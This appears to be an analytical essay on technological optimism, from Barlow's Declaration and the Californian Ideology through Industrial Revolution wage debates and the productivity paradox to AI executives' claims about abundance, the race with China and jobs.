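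John Perry Barlow, a former Wyoming rancher who wrote lyrics for the Grateful Dead, started with a narrower grievance. In February 1996 President Clinton signed a Telecommunications Act that made it a crime to send indecent material online where children might see it. Barlow complained in a covering email that swearing on the internet could now cost someone $250,000. But in *A Declaration of the Independence of Cyberspace*, Barlow (1996) told the governments of the world that they had "no sovereignty where we gather" and no moral right to rule there. He said people online would deal with any real wrongs by their own means, which he hoped to base on the Golden Rule. He called cyberspace "an act of nature" and, in the same sentence, the product of "our collective actions", which is the confusion between nature and human action that Geuss warned against.

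Barlow was protesting against censorship, not defending companies, and he attacked the "information industries" for trying to own speech. Others later used his text to argue against regulating broadband companies. *Two Declarations of Independence* (2008), on a free-market technology blog, recommended it as "a stirring call against regulation" when Americans were debating net neutrality, the principle that broadband companies should not favour some internet traffic over the rest.

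The most cheerful forecast was "The Long Boom" (*Wired*, July 1997), in which Peter Schwartz and Peter Leyden promised 25 years of prosperity, freedom and a better environment for the whole world, writing as if they were looking back from 2020. American productivity growth did pick up in the late 1990s, but technology shares began to collapse in March 2000. *Radical Capitalists Not So Radical* (2007), a hostile blog post, complains that telling the future as history gave the argument "an undeserved aura of certainty". Schwartz and Leyden did give a perceptive list of ten things that could spoil the boom, including a new cold war with China, a corrupt Russia, terrorism and an uncontrollable plague.

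Louis Rossetto, the editor of *Wired*, denied that the magazine was promoting anything. He told Hudson in an interview (*What Kind of Libertarian?*, 1996) that critics were blaming "the weatherperson for the weather" and that the left should "stop fighting the inevitable". But he also said that covering the revolution "is itself being an agent of change", which contradicts his comparison, because a weather forecaster does not affect the weather.

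### The Californian Ideology and its critics

Barbrook and Cameron (1995), two media scholars at the University of Westminster in London, gave this outlook its lasting name in *The Californian Ideology*. They argued that it combined "the free-wheeling spirit of the hippies and the entrepreneurial zeal of the yuppies". The hippies hoped for an electronic agora where everyone could speak without censorship, while the free-market right hoped for an electronic marketplace where anyone could become a successful entrepreneur. People would ordinarily have to choose between these futures, but believers thought technology would bring about both.

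Barbrook and Cameron thought the outlook appealed especially to a "virtual class" of engineers, programmers and designers. Managers could not put these workers on an assembly line, so they hired them on fixed-term contracts. The work paid well and gave them a lot of independence, but did not guarantee another contract. Barbrook later told Schneider (2023), in *Polemic Becomes Canon*, that the ideology was "not aimed at the general population". If he is right, the ideology might help explain why programmers worked nights and weekends, but it is little evidence of what the public believed.

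The essay's main charge is that the optimists ignored the other people who had paid for the technology or built it. For its first twenty years, the internet depended almost entirely on federal money. IBM built its first programmable digital computer at the request of the Defense Department, and amateurs invented the personal computer. Barbrook and Cameron also pointed to the non-union workers in Silicon Valley's unhealthy chip factories and to poor neighbourhoods without network access. They mocked the optimists' talk of "Jeffersonian democracy" because Thomas Jefferson had owned nearly 200 slaves.

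The point about public money is well founded, and it refutes the claim that private enterprise created the internet alone. But it doesn't settle how governments should regulate a network once it exists. A state that funds research well may still set telephone prices badly. Barbrook and Cameron's own example of a better way was Minitel, a French network for which the state telephone company gave away terminals. Millions of people used it to book tickets and to talk, but it did not become the world's network. Barbrook told Schneider that getting Europe's national telephone monopolies to work together would have been very difficult.

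Rossetto replied that the essay showed a profound ignorance of economics. Gary Kamiya, writing in *Salon*, accepted several of its main points but thought it ludicrous to treat high-tech libertarianism as a revival of racism. Barbrook has since acknowledged that he and Cameron did no research in the Bay Area because they were busy setting up a master's course, which the essay was partly meant to promote. They relied on books, magazines and the internet, so the essay is a good reading of *Wired* but a weak survey of Silicon Valley.

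Turner's later research supports Barbrook and Cameron's description but offers a different explanation. They saw a "bizarre fusion" of opposites, while he found that one wing of the counterculture had always suited business. Other critics doubt that ideas did the damage at all. A 2018 column in Communications of the ACM blamed hippies for ruining the internet, and one correspondent replied that the internet's faults were "pathologies of capitalism" that appeared only once large companies arrived.

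### Disruption

In the 2000s and 2010s, "disruption" became the industry's favourite word for its effect on others. Clayton Christensen, a professor at Harvard Business School, had given the word a technical meaning in *The Innovator's Dilemma* (1997). A disruptive product starts out worse than existing ones by the standards of the leading firms' best customers, but it is cheaper, simpler or smaller. The leading firms sensibly ignore it, because those customers don't want it and the profits are low. The product improves until it is good enough for the main market, and by then the newcomers are ahead.

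Christensen's main example was the disk drive. Makers of minicomputers wanted 8-inch drives with more capacity, so the leading firms kept improving those. New firms sold 5.25-inch drives, which held less, to makers of desktop computers. The small drives improved quickly, and minicomputer makers eventually bought them too. Christensen was explaining how well-run firms can fail. He wasn't arguing that their failure is good for society or that a newcomer may ignore the law.

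Uber, founded in 2009, shows how far the word "disruption" moved from its original meaning. Uber's app let people summon a car by phone, and in many cities the company started operating without the licences that taxis needed, then asked its customers to help change the rules. Supporters called this disruption, but Christensen and two co-authors argued in a 2015 article that Uber didn't fit the theory, because it had begun by offering a better service to ordinary taxi customers. Riders did benefit. One study, co-written by an Uber economist, estimated that Uber's basic service was worth $6.8 billion more to Americans in 2015 than they paid for it.

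That estimate leaves out taxi drivers' losses and the terms on which Uber's drivers worked. In 2020 Uber, Lyft and other companies spent about $200 million on a California ballot measure that let them keep treating drivers as contractors, and voters approved it. *Thirty Years On, the Californian Ideology is Alive and Well* (Schneider, 2025) uses the term "innovation amnesia" for the wider habit of forgetting earlier social arrangements when a new technology undermines them. Some of those arrangements deserved to go, such as limits on taxi numbers that kept fares high, but the arrival of a new app doesn't show which ones.

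The historian Jill Lepore attacked the theory in "The Disruption Machine", published in the *New Yorker* in 2014. She argued that Christensen had chosen his cases to fit and stopped following them too soon. Seagate, a disk-drive maker that he presented as a casualty, doubled its sales between 1989 and 1990 and was still among the largest manufacturers decades later. Lepore also objected to treating a theory of why businesses fail as a law of history and applying it to schools, hospitals and newspapers. Christensen replied that she had ignored his later books, in which he had revised the theory. The following year, Andrew King and Baljir Baatartogtokh asked experts about 77 of Christensen's examples and found that only seven fitted all four parts of the theory, so disruption does happen, but much less often than the word's popularity suggests.

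### Did the optimists shape the law?

The **Telecommunications Act of 1996** favoured competition over regulated monopoly, as the Magna Carta had eighteen months earlier. But the House had already passed two similar bills in June 1994, two months before the Magna Carta appeared. Local telephone, long-distance and cable companies, which had far more money than any magazine, had been fighting over each other's markets since the break-up of AT&T's monopoly in 1984.

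Congress also departed from the optimists' programme. It made local telephone companies open their networks to rivals on regulated terms, created subsidies to connect schools and libraries, and restricted indecent speech. Rossetto told Hudson that *Wired* had "very little impact" on the law, and cited the speech rules as proof. He had a reason to play down the magazine's influence, since critics were calling him a mouthpiece for business, but the record supports his claim. The Act had mixed results. Long-distance calls got cheaper, continuing an earlier trend, while many of the new local telephone companies went bankrupt and the large companies merged.

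**Section 230** was a short provision in the same Act. In 1995 a New York court ruled that Prodigy, an online service, could be liable as the publisher of a user's defamatory message, because it screened what people posted. The ruling made it legally safer for a service to remove nothing. Christopher Cox, a Republican, and Ron Wyden, a Democrat, wrote an amendment to reverse that effect, and the House adopted it by 420 votes to 4. Websites are generally not liable under Section 230 for what their users write, and they can remove material without losing that protection.

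The optimists' ideas influenced Section 230, which commits the United States to preserving a "vibrant and competitive free market" online, "unfettered by Federal or State regulation". But the Prodigy ruling explains why Congress acted when it did, and even a legislator with no interest in cyberspace could see that punishing online services for moderating content was perverse. Barlow cannot have inspired the provision, because he published his Declaration to protest the finished Act. The Supreme Court struck down the Act's indecency rules in 1997 but left Section 230 in place.

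Section 230 has done a great deal of good by letting Wikipedia, review sites and small forums publish what strangers write without risking ruinous lawsuits. It has also left some victims without a remedy. In 1995 an anonymous user of America Online (AOL) posted Kenneth Zeran's telephone number in fake advertisements for T-shirts joking about the Oklahoma City bombing. Zeran received death threats and repeatedly asked AOL for help, but in 1997 a federal appeals court held that Section 230 protected the company even after he had told it about the posts.

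The case that the optimists influenced policy is strongest for the Framework for Global Electronic Commerce, which the Clinton administration issued in July 1997. Its first principle was that "the private sector should lead". Its other principles included that governments should avoid undue restrictions and keep any necessary laws minimal, predictable and simple. It proposed a tariff-free internet and left privacy protection mostly to industry. No court ruling had forced the administration to act, and the Framework's language closely resembles what the optimists had been writing for years.

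But the policy also suited American companies, which led the new trade and stood to gain if other countries didn't tax or restrict it. Ira Magaziner, who directed the work, had earlier designed Clinton's ambitious plan for health insurance, so he was not opposed to government intervention in general. Copyright helps to separate the influence of ideas from that of commercial interests. Dyson and her co-authors had suggested that the market might make much of copyright unnecessary, and Barlow wanted information to circulate freely. But the administration supported stronger protection, and Congress passed it in 1998. Officials adopted the parts of the doctrine that large companies liked and rejected the part that threatened film studios and record labels. This suggests that the ideas had most influence where they already suited commercial interests.

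The light rules made it easier for small sellers to reach foreign customers, and in 1998 the members of the World Trade Organization agreed not to charge customs duties on electronic transmissions. The results for privacy were worse. In 2000 the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer regulator, found that only 20 per cent of a random sample of commercial websites gave visitors all four of notice, choice, access to their data and security, even in part. The commission asked for a privacy law, but Congress, which had closed its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995, did not pass a general one.

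### The Techno-Optimist Manifesto

Marc Andreessen helped create the first popular web browser in 1993 and later co-founded Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI. In October 2023 he published "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto", which states openly much of what the earlier writers had assumed. He argues that societies must grow or stagnate, and that growth can come only from more people, more natural resources or better technology. Because populations are levelling off and resources are limited, he concludes that technology is the only lasting source. He thinks markets direct technology best, because no central planner knows enough to do so. He calls the combination of the two a "techno-capital machine" that keeps making people richer.

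Most economists would accept that long-run growth depends on technology, but that doesn't mean less regulation always produces more growth. Air travel grew enormously under strict safety rules, which helped persuade passengers to fly. Andreessen also writes that slowing AI will lead to deaths, and that deaths AI could have prevented are "a form of murder". He counts the people who die because a useful product comes late but leaves out those who die because a dangerous one comes early, and a regulator has to weigh both.

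On fairness, Andreessen cites an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that innovators keep only about 2 per cent of the value they create. He concludes that innovation in a market is "inherently philanthropic", the word Ure had used for factory machinery in 1835. Nordhaus's figure, an average for American business over half a century, shows that consumers gain a great deal, but not who bears the losses or whether a particular technology is worth having. Andreessen also keeps the old work ethic. He rejects a universal basic income because he thinks people were meant to be useful and proud, and that it would turn them into "zoo animals" kept by the state.

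Andreessen lists his enemies, which he says are bad ideas, not bad people. They include sustainability, social responsibility, the precautionary principle and "existential risk", the possibility that a technology could destroy humanity. Fortune (2026) picks out "tech ethics" and "trust and safety", the name online platforms give to the departments that deal with abuse. The list also includes monopolies, cartels and regulatory capture, so he is not simply defending every large company. But by naming whole fields of inquiry as enemies, he gives readers a reason to dismiss warnings before examining them.

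The manifesto borrowed from "effective accelerationism", or e/acc, a movement that a pseudonymous user called Beff Jezos announced online in May 2022. *Forbes* later identified him as the physicist Guillaume Verdon. According to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*, e/acc's followers oppose both effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, and AI safety. They call cautious people "decels", short for decelerationists. The founders say they support work on making AI reliable and object only to letting fear direct it. An informal poll of followers found them about evenly split between left and right.

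Andreessen took these ideas into party politics. As Schneider recounts, he was dismayed that employees at companies he had invested in were questioning their products' effects on society and even the for-profit corporation itself. He told the *New York Times* that the Californian ideology had been "real and correct". In July 2024 he and his partner Ben Horowitz, long a Democratic donor, announced their support for Donald Trump. They objected to the Biden administration's approach to AI and its treatment of cryptocurrency, and to a proposed tax on unrealised investment gains, so their motives were partly financial.

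The ideology alone can't explain the change of party, because it had coexisted with support for Democrats for three decades. Compact's *The Nerd Reich*, a review of a 2026 book on the subject, reports that 80 per cent of technology chief executives donated to Hillary Clinton's side in 2016. It also cites a 2017 survey of 600 members of the technology elite, of whom 8 per cent had voted for Trump. McGillis (2026), in *How liberals lost tech*, argues that the break began before the Biden administration, which many commentators say drove the industry away by moving too far left.

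Writers revisiting Barbrook and Cameron's essay also disagree about how much of it still applies. Schneider thinks the ideology still thrives. American Affairs points to the Department of Government Efficiency, the cost-cutting team Elon Musk led in 2025. Its members set out to overhaul federal agencies from within, so it is hard to describe them as wanting nothing to do with the state. The historian Quinn Slobodian, interviewed in Chicago Booth's *How ‘Muskism’ Is Changing American Capitalism*, also no longer treats libertarianism as the key to understanding Silicon Valley. Gane and Burrows argue that its radical wing opposes democratic control over government more than government itself, and they cite the public contracts of Palantir, a data company Peter Thiel co-founded.

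Barlow wanted officials to stay away, whereas many AI investors now want them as customers and allies. Trump revoked Biden's main executive order on AI in January 2025, during his first week back in office. Sriram Krishnan, a former partner at Andreessen's firm, joined the White House as an AI adviser.

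## Did the gains promised in those periods arrive, and for whom?

Ure promised factory workers "good, unfailing wages", and "The Long Boom" promised the whole world 25 years of prosperity. Enough time has passed to check both forecasts. British living standards eventually rose enormously, but historians still disagree about how much the first generations of factory workers gained. The computing industry's record is shorter and more mixed.

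### Wages in industrial Britain

*Engels' pause* (Allen, 2009) compares British workers' output with their real wages, meaning what their pay could buy. From 1780 to 1840, output per worker grew by 46 per cent, but real wages grew by only 12 per cent. Over the next sixty years, real wages grew faster than output, rising 123 per cent while output per worker rose 90 per cent. Allen named the period of slow wage growth after Friedrich Engels, who wrote in 1845 that industrialists were growing rich on the misery of wage earners.

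The 12 per cent figure comes from the economic historian Charles Feinstein. In *Pessimism Perpetuated* (1998), he also allowed for unemployment, the number of dependants and the costs of town life, and concluded that the average working-class family's standard of living improved by less than 15 per cent between the 1780s and the 1850s.

Other economists have found much larger gains. According to Econlib's overview, Peter Lindert and Jeffrey Williamson estimated in 1983 that blue-collar workers' real wages grew slowly until 1819 and then doubled by 1851. Gregory Clark and, more recently, Jane Humphries and Jacob Weisdorf also published favourable estimates. *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution* (Crafts, 2020) gives figures for the same sixty years, so several of the series can be compared.

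| Estimate | Rise in real wages, 1780–1840 |
|---|---|
| Feinstein | 12% |
| Allen, with his own price index | 18% |
| Humphries and Weisdorf | 35% |
| Clark | 46.5% |

Crafts also recalculated the growth in output per worker and got 39 per cent instead of 46. By Clark's estimate, wages more than kept up with output, but by Feinstein's they grew less than a third as much.

Clark and Feinstein disagree mainly about prices. To turn money wages into real wages, an economist has to decide how much of a family's budget went on bread, rent or clothing, and which records of their prices to trust. Allen's 2007 paper *Pessimism Preserved* combined what he considered the best parts of Clark's and Feinstein's price indices and got a result close to Feinstein's. Allen was not neutral in the dispute, but Crafts, who rejects much of Allen's account, also sees no good reason to prefer the wage data of Clark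 or of Humphries and Weisdorf.

The series also cover different people and different amounts of work. *The Condition of the Working Class in England, 1209-2004* (Clark, 2005) uses the pay of building workers. Broadberry, Campbell and colleagues (2017) object that Clark's estimates of national income start from men's daily wages and assume the number of days worked each year never changed. If people began working more days a year, a daily wage misses both the extra income and the lost leisure. Lindert and Williamson's figures leave out people who worked at home or for themselves, some of whom did very badly.

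Handloom weavers are the best-known example. Machine spinning at first helped them by making yarn plentiful, and Crafts reports that their pay reached 23 shillings a week in 1805. After the power loom arrived, their pay fell to just over six shillings by 1830, the same as in 1770. Their number fell from 240,000 in 1820 to 43,000 in 1850. New work appeared elsewhere, as Ure had said it would. Lower-middle-class families, such as those of clerks and shopkeepers, grew from 8.6 per cent of all families in 1798 to 15.4 per cent in 1846, but few of the displaced weavers are likely to have become clerks.

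### Why wages lagged behind

Allen's explanation for the delay in wage growth starts with a shortage of capital. Each new industrial job required equipment, and usually also housing and streets in a growing town, and employers could not easily substitute extra workers for these. When inventions made investment more rewarding after 1800, the profit rate rose from about 10 per cent in the late eighteenth century to over 20 per cent by the mid-nineteenth. Workers saved almost nothing, so the money for investment came from profits and rents. By about 1850 the country had built up enough capital to match its new technology, and wages began to rise with productivity. Rapid population growth lengthened the delay. When Allen removed it from his simulation, wages nearly kept pace with output.

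If Allen is right, the owners' high profits paid for the investment that later raised wages. This is a better defence of the factory system than most of what Ure wrote, although many of the workers who endured the earlier hardship did not live to benefit.

Crafts doubts that profits grew at the workers' expense. Between 1770 and 1840, output per worker rose by 44 per cent. Wages rose by 40 per cent measured against the prices of British output, but by only 27 per cent measured against the cost of living. The two measures differ because cotton cloth, much of which Britain exported, became much cheaper, while workers spent much of their money on other things. An employer could therefore pay out the same share of his revenue in wages while his workers could afford little more than before.

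By Crafts's estimate, labour received 61 per cent of national income in 1770 and 60 per cent in 1860. The share going to profits rose, but at the expense of landowners. In Allen's later figures, drawn from contemporary tables of families and incomes, labour's share was also the same in 1846 as in 1798. Engels was therefore probably wrong that manufacturers were taking the workers' share of income, but right that workers were gaining very little. Even on Crafts's figures, the purchasing power of wages rose by less than 12 per cent in the fifty years to 1820.

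That may still have been an achievement. The population was growing so fast that, by Crafts's calculation, wages would have fallen by about a quarter in earlier times. The new technology may have benefited workers greatly by preventing that fall, but they would have had no way of noticing.

Atkinson (2025), who writes for a pro-technology think tank in Washington, argues in *Misunderstanding the British Industrial Revolution Is Reinforcing Technology Pessimism About AI* that opponents of business are using the "pause" to slow AI down. He correctly cites Crafts's finding that labour's share hardly changed. But he also denies that the average worker waited fifty years for higher wages, and Crafts's figures for purchasing power offer little support for this denial. He adds that Engels's name on the theory should make readers suspicious. This is the genetic fallacy, and Allen, not Engels, coined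 the phrase.

### Health and the later rise

Life expectancy at birth in England rose from 35 years in 1781 to 40 in 1851, according to Econlib, but conditions in the towns may have been much worse than the average. The historians Simon Szreter and Graham Mooney argued that industrial cities suffered a mortality crisis in the 1830s and 1840s. Davenport (2020), in *Urbanization and mortality in Britain, c. 1800–50*, found that death rates rose in the second quarter of the nineteenth century across much of the country, not only in industrial cities. In a reply to Szreter and Mooney, *Nineteenth-century mortality trends*, Davenport attributes much of the increase to a more dangerous form of scarlet fever. It killed young children in villages as well as towns, so if Davenport is right, factories were not the main cause.

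Evidence from heights has a similar weakness. Records of army recruits suggest that men born in the 1830s and 1840s were shorter than those born a generation earlier, a sign of poor food or more disease in childhood. But most recruits were volunteers. When civilian jobs paid well, tall and healthy men may have stayed out of the army, so the average height of recruits could fall even if the population's did not.

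The gains became hard to dispute in the second half of the century. According to Econlib, average income per person doubled between 1760 and 1860, and although the share going to the poorest 65 per cent of people fell from 29 to 25 per cent, their incomes still rose by more than 70 per cent. Real wages then rose faster than ever before, and life expectancy in Britain is now about twice what it was in 1851. Atkinson estimates that median wages have increased fifteen- to twentyfold or more over the long run. Ure's claim that machinery would enrich ordinary people was correct over the long run, though he had made it to people already working in the mills.

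His claim that machines lightened labour has less support. John Stuart Mill, the leading economist of the time, wrote in 1848 that it was questionable whether they had yet "lightened the day's toil of any human being". DeLong (2023), in *The Hinge of Human History*, notes that Mill kept this sentence in the 1871 edition, and thinks Mill was right about the world as a whole. By the estimates he cites, workers' real wages in Amsterdam, Milan and Beijing were substantially lower in 1870 than 150 years earlier.

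### Computers and the productivity paradox

Steam power took a long time to make Britain richer. Crafts calculates that it added only 0.02 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth between 1800 and 1830. Its largest contribution, 0.41 points a year, came between 1850 and 1870, nearly a century after James Watt patented his engine. Early engines burned too much coal to be worth using in most industries.

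Economists noticed a similar delay with computers. In 1987 Robert Solow wrote, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." Output per hour in American business grew by nearly 3 per cent a year between 1947 and 1973, but by only about 1.5 per cent a year from then until 1995, even as firms were buying computers in large numbers.

In 1990 the historian Paul David offered an explanation for why computers had not yet raised productivity much. Factories that replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor had gained little. The big gains came decades later, when owners gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building around the flow of work. David suggested that offices might need the same kind of reorganisation. Other economists pointed out that computers were still a small part of all business equipment, so even very productive ones could not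 add much to total output.

Productivity growth then doubled, to about 3 per cent a year between 1995 and 2004. The Federal Reserve economists Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel attributed about two-thirds of the acceleration in the late 1990s to making and using information technology. The optimists at *Wired* had been right that a surge was coming, but it lasted about a decade. From 2005 to 2019 growth returned to roughly 1.5 per cent a year, even though smartphones, online shopping and cloud computing were spreading.

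The statistics may miss the value of free services such as search engines and online maps. In 2017 Chad Syverson, an economist at the University of Chicago, tested whether this could explain the slowdown in productivity growth. If productivity had kept growing at its earlier pace, the American economy would have produced roughly $3 trillion more a year by the mid-2010s. The estimates he examined for the value of digital services were far smaller. People probably gained more from the internet than the official figures record, but not enough to make up for the slowdown.

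### Automation and pay

Conversable Economist's *Is the US Economy Having an Engels Pause* (2019) compares the United States of recent decades to Britain in the early nineteenth century, with rapid technical progress, soaring profits and stagnant pay for typical workers in both periods. Real pay fell for some groups, including men who had not finished high school, who earned about 15 per cent less in the 2010s than in 1980.

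In their 2022 paper "Tasks, Automation, and the Rise in U.S. Wage Inequality", Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo estimated how much of this was due to automation. They divided American workers into 500 groups by education, age, sex, ethnicity and birthplace. They looked for industries where labour's share of income had fallen, especially where the fall accompanied the adoption of robots, specialised software and other automation. A group counted as heavily exposed to automation if many of its members had done routine work in those industries in 1980. Young men without degrees who worked on assembly lines were heavily exposed, while women with postgraduate degrees were hardly exposed.

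Wages fell behind for the groups of workers exposed to automation. Acemoglu and Restrepo concluded that automation accounts for between 50 and 70 per cent of the change in the American wage structure from 1980 to 2016. The result held when they allowed for weaker unions, imports from China and the growing market power of large firms. They also found that automation on this scale could have raised productivity only modestly. A self-checkout till, for example, can replace a cashier without being much better at the job, so the cashier loses a lot while shoppers gain little.

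The estimate has two main weaknesses. It compares groups, so it explains why some fell behind others better than what happened to everyone's pay. Labour's share of an industry's income can also fall for reasons other than automation, and statistical controls may only partly remove their effects. Lawrence Mishel and Josh Bivens, of the union-backed Economic Policy Institute, blame policy instead, attributing more than half of the gap between productivity and typical pay to high unemployment, weaker collective bargaining and the terms on which the country opened to trade. The effects of automation and policy are difficult to separate, because an employer who can automate a job has less reason to give in to the union.

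### What innovators keep

The optimists' best figure, which Andreessen borrowed, comes from a 2004 paper by William Nordhaus. Nordhaus estimated that innovators in American business kept about 2.2 per cent of the value of their innovations between 1948 and 2001. He first estimated how much of the gain from new technology went to firms as profit above a normal return on their investment, and then how quickly competition reduced that profit.

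Suppose a new machine cuts the cost of making shoes by $100 million a year. By Nordhaus's estimates, the innovators keep about $7 million in the first year, and customers get the other $93 million through lower prices. Rivals then copy the machine, and the innovators' extra profit shrinks by about a fifth each year, to less than $1 million after ten years, while shoe prices stay low. Over the life of the invention, with later years given less weight, the innovators keep about 2 per cent of the gains.

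This is strong evidence against the idea that inventors and their backers take most of what technology creates. But suppose the machine puts 500 shoemakers out of work, and each loses $60,000 before finding a job that pays as well. Their losses come to $30 million. The country is still far ahead, but the shoemakers' only gain is the same discount on shoes that everyone else gets. Nordhaus did not set out to measure such losses.

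Nordhaus's figure also combines all customers, although people who buy more gain more, and some buyers live abroad. Foreigners who bought British cotton received part of the gain from the spinning mule, which helps explain why Lancashire's wages did not buy more. His data end in 2001, and his result depends on rivals copying an invention quickly. Rivals have found it much harder to copy a search engine or a social network that already has a billion users.

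### Do gains spread without a fight?

Atkinson argues that competition spreads the gains. A firm that installs a labour-saving machine has to lower its prices because its rivals will install the same machine, so no owner can keep all the benefit for long. Nordhaus's estimate and the enormous rise in wages since 1850 both support his argument. On this view, the best policy is to let new technology spread and wait for the gains to follow.

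In *Power and Progress* (2023), Acemoglu and Simon Johnson reject the belief that higher productivity automatically raises wages, which they call the "productivity bandwagon". They argue that wages rise only if the technology makes additional workers useful to employers, for instance by creating new tasks, and workers have enough power to claim part of the gain. They think both conditions were absent in Britain's early cotton mills. Later in the nineteenth century, railways created many new kinds of job, while unions grew and more men got the vote. In the United States after 1945, strong unions and new technology that still needed many workers brought rapid and widely shared growth.

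Acemoglu and Johnson's claim that wages rise *only* when workers can force them up is probably too strong, because British wages were rising before most workers had formal power. Allen's figures show real wages growing by 0.86 per cent a year between 1830 and 1860, but most working men in the towns could not vote until 1867, and unions had no secure legal status until 1871. Allen's model includes neither votes nor unions, yet it reproduces the turning point in wages. Acemoglu and Johnson can reply that workers had influence before they had votes, since campaigners won limits on factory hours in 1833 and 1847. That is a good explanation of the shorter working day but a weaker one of higher pay.

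The evidence from public health supports them better. *The contribution of infrastructure investment to Britain's urban mortality decline, 1861–1900* (Chapman, 2019) found that local government investment explained about 30 per cent of the fall in urban death rates, and perhaps as much as 60 per cent. Competition between mill owners would not have built a city's sewers. But *Democratic Reform and Opposition to Government Expenditure* (Chapman, 2018) found that giving poorer townspeople the vote could slow investment, because they did not want to pay the local taxes.

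Comparing countries that adopted the same technology is another way to test the two views. Computers spread across all rich countries after 1980, but the *World Inequality Report 2018* estimated that the top 1 per cent's share of income roughly doubled in the United States, to 20 per cent, while in western Europe it rose only from 10 to 12 per cent. If both figures are right, technology alone can't explain the American increase. However, the economists Gerald Auten and David Splinter treat income missing from tax returns differently and find a much smaller rise in the United States, with almost none after taxes and benefits.

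The labour shortage that followed the Covid-19 pandemic gave economists a test within one country. David Autor, Arindrajit Dube and Annie McGrew found that pay for the lowest-paid American workers rose fast enough to undo about a third of the growth in wage inequality since 1980. Restaurants and warehouses were short of staff, and their workers could leave for better offers. No new technology had favoured low-paid workers in those few years, and unions had not revived. Employers were competing, as Atkinson would expect, but workers gained because the shortage gave them the bargaining power that Acemoglu and Johnson think they need.

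## How do the leaders of AI companies describe the change they are causing?

Several heads of AI companies expect their products to reduce employers' need for workers, and some think AI could end that need. They also promise that everyone will be much richer. In their essays and speeches since 2024, they agree far more about this increase in wealth than about how much work will be left for people.

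### Abundance

Altman set out his hopes in "The Intelligence Age", an essay he posted on his website in September 2024. VentureBeat quoted three achievements he expected AI to help bring about: "fixing the climate, establishing a space colony, and the discovery of all physics". *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence could be just ‘a few thousand days’ away* (Morris, 2024) reports his remark that superintelligence, meaning AI more capable than any human, was possible within that time. Three thousand days from the essay's publication would end in December 2032.

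Altman also used the essay to call for cheaper computing power. According to heise online's *OpenAI boss predicts "age of intelligence"*, he warned that without it, AI could end up as a tool for the rich and wars could break out over AI. He may be right, but OpenAI would also benefit from lower prices, since it spends most of its money on computing power.

In "The Gentle Singularity", from June 2025, Altman explains how he expects the abundance to come about. The futurist Ray Kurzweil popularised the word "singularity" in a 2005 book. According to Fortune (2026), the book predicted human-level AI around 2029 and a merger of people and computers around 2045. Altman describes several self-reinforcing loops, in which AI speeds up research into better AI, the money AI earns pays for more data centres, and robots build more robots, which build chip factories. He argues that once machines build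 the data centres, the cost of intelligence should fall to near the cost of electricity, and that "intelligence too cheap to meter" is within reach. Lewis Strauss, the head of the US Atomic Energy Commission, made the same promise about electricity in 1954, but Americans still pay for the electricity they use.

Even if Altman is right about the cost of intelligence, only some prices would fall with it. Software and legal advice are expensive mainly because skilled people make them, whereas a flat in London is expensive because of where it is. For a similar reason, cheap cotton cloth did little for British workers' budgets.

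In *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), Amodei argues for his main forecast, whereas Altman mostly asserts his in "The Intelligence Age". Amodei imagines "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" and asks how much faster science would go if intelligence were plentiful. He estimates that about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique, drives more than half of all progress in biology. A small number of people make these discoveries, often the same people repeatedly, and often later than they could have. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to turn it into a tool for editing genes. Amodei infers that a shortage of talent is holding biology back, and that AI could deliver 50 to 100 years of progress in five to ten. He doubts that it could do so in one year, because cells take time to grow and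 patients take time to respond to a drug.

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, talks of "radical abundance". He told the *Guardian* in August 2025 that the change from AI could be ten times bigger than the industrial revolution and perhaps ten times faster. He added that society would have to share the gains fairly, but called that more of a political question.

On 29 September 2026, Elon Musk, whose companies make AI models and humanoid robots, predicted an "age of abundance" at a White House meeting between technology executives and President Trump. In *Elon Musk*, Hilotin (2026) reports that he said everyone in the world could have better medical care than anyone in the room, including Musk. He also promised a "universal high income", a phrase he has used since 2023 to distinguish his forecast from a basic income.

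Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, wants to give each person a "personal superintelligence". In August 2026 he published a letter, *The Future is for Everyone*, in which he promises everyone an agent that works for them day and night, a tutor with a doctorate in every subject and the tools to start a business. Billions of people would get a free version, and those who wanted more computing power would bid for it in an auction. Zuckerberg writes that the auction would direct computing power to whatever people "collectively find most valuable". But bidders express value in money, so a rich person with a trivial request could outbid a poor person with an urgent one. The auction also implies that intelligence would still be scarce, not abundant.

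### Inevitability and the race with China

Altman's 2025 essay opens with "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." An event horizon is the boundary of a black hole, beyond which nothing can turn back. Yet Altman then lists decisions people still have to make, such as how much freedom to give users and how to keep superintelligence from being "too concentrated with any person, company, or country". Dyson and her co-authors had also presented the Third Wave as irreversible while leaving people choices about it.

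Amodei expects AI to improve health and reduce poverty almost by its nature, but sees "no strong reason" to expect the same for democracy and peace, because AI also makes propaganda and surveillance more effective. The triumph of liberal democracy, he writes, is "not guaranteed, perhaps not even likely". He therefore proposes an "entente strategy", in which a coalition of democracies would build up AI quickly and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips. The coalition would use its military superiority as a threat and a share of AI's benefits as an incentive. If everything went well, he thinks, the result could be an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union collapsed.

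Altman had made a similar case in the *Washington Post* in July 2024. He wrote that either the United States and its allies would lead in AI or authoritarian governments would, and that there was "no third option". He asked for more data centres and power plants, tighter security and clearer rules on exports. In his letter, Zuckerberg agrees that Americans will be safer and richer if their country leads, and complains that it is harder to build infrastructure in the United States than in China. But on safety, he takes the rivalry as a reason for governments to be very careful about restricting what people can do with AI, especially if other nations are less strict.

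A democracy has good reason to fear an authoritarian state with the most powerful AI. But Amodei's strategy is in tension with the claim that AI is inevitable, because it depends on governments being able to delay AI in other countries. A government that can slow China's progress by withholding chips could also slow its own companies, though it may choose not to for fear that China would catch up. Each side's belief that the other won't stop also gives it a reason to speed up, a good example of what Geuss called a self-fulfilling belief.

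### Will there still be work?

The leaders disagree most about jobs, and several of them have changed their emphasis.

| | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Altman | June 2025: "whole classes of jobs" will go away | May 2026: "delighted to be wrong" about entry-level office jobs |
| Amodei | October 2024: most people keep working at first, but perhaps not in the long run | May 2025: half of entry-level white-collar jobs could go within one to five years |
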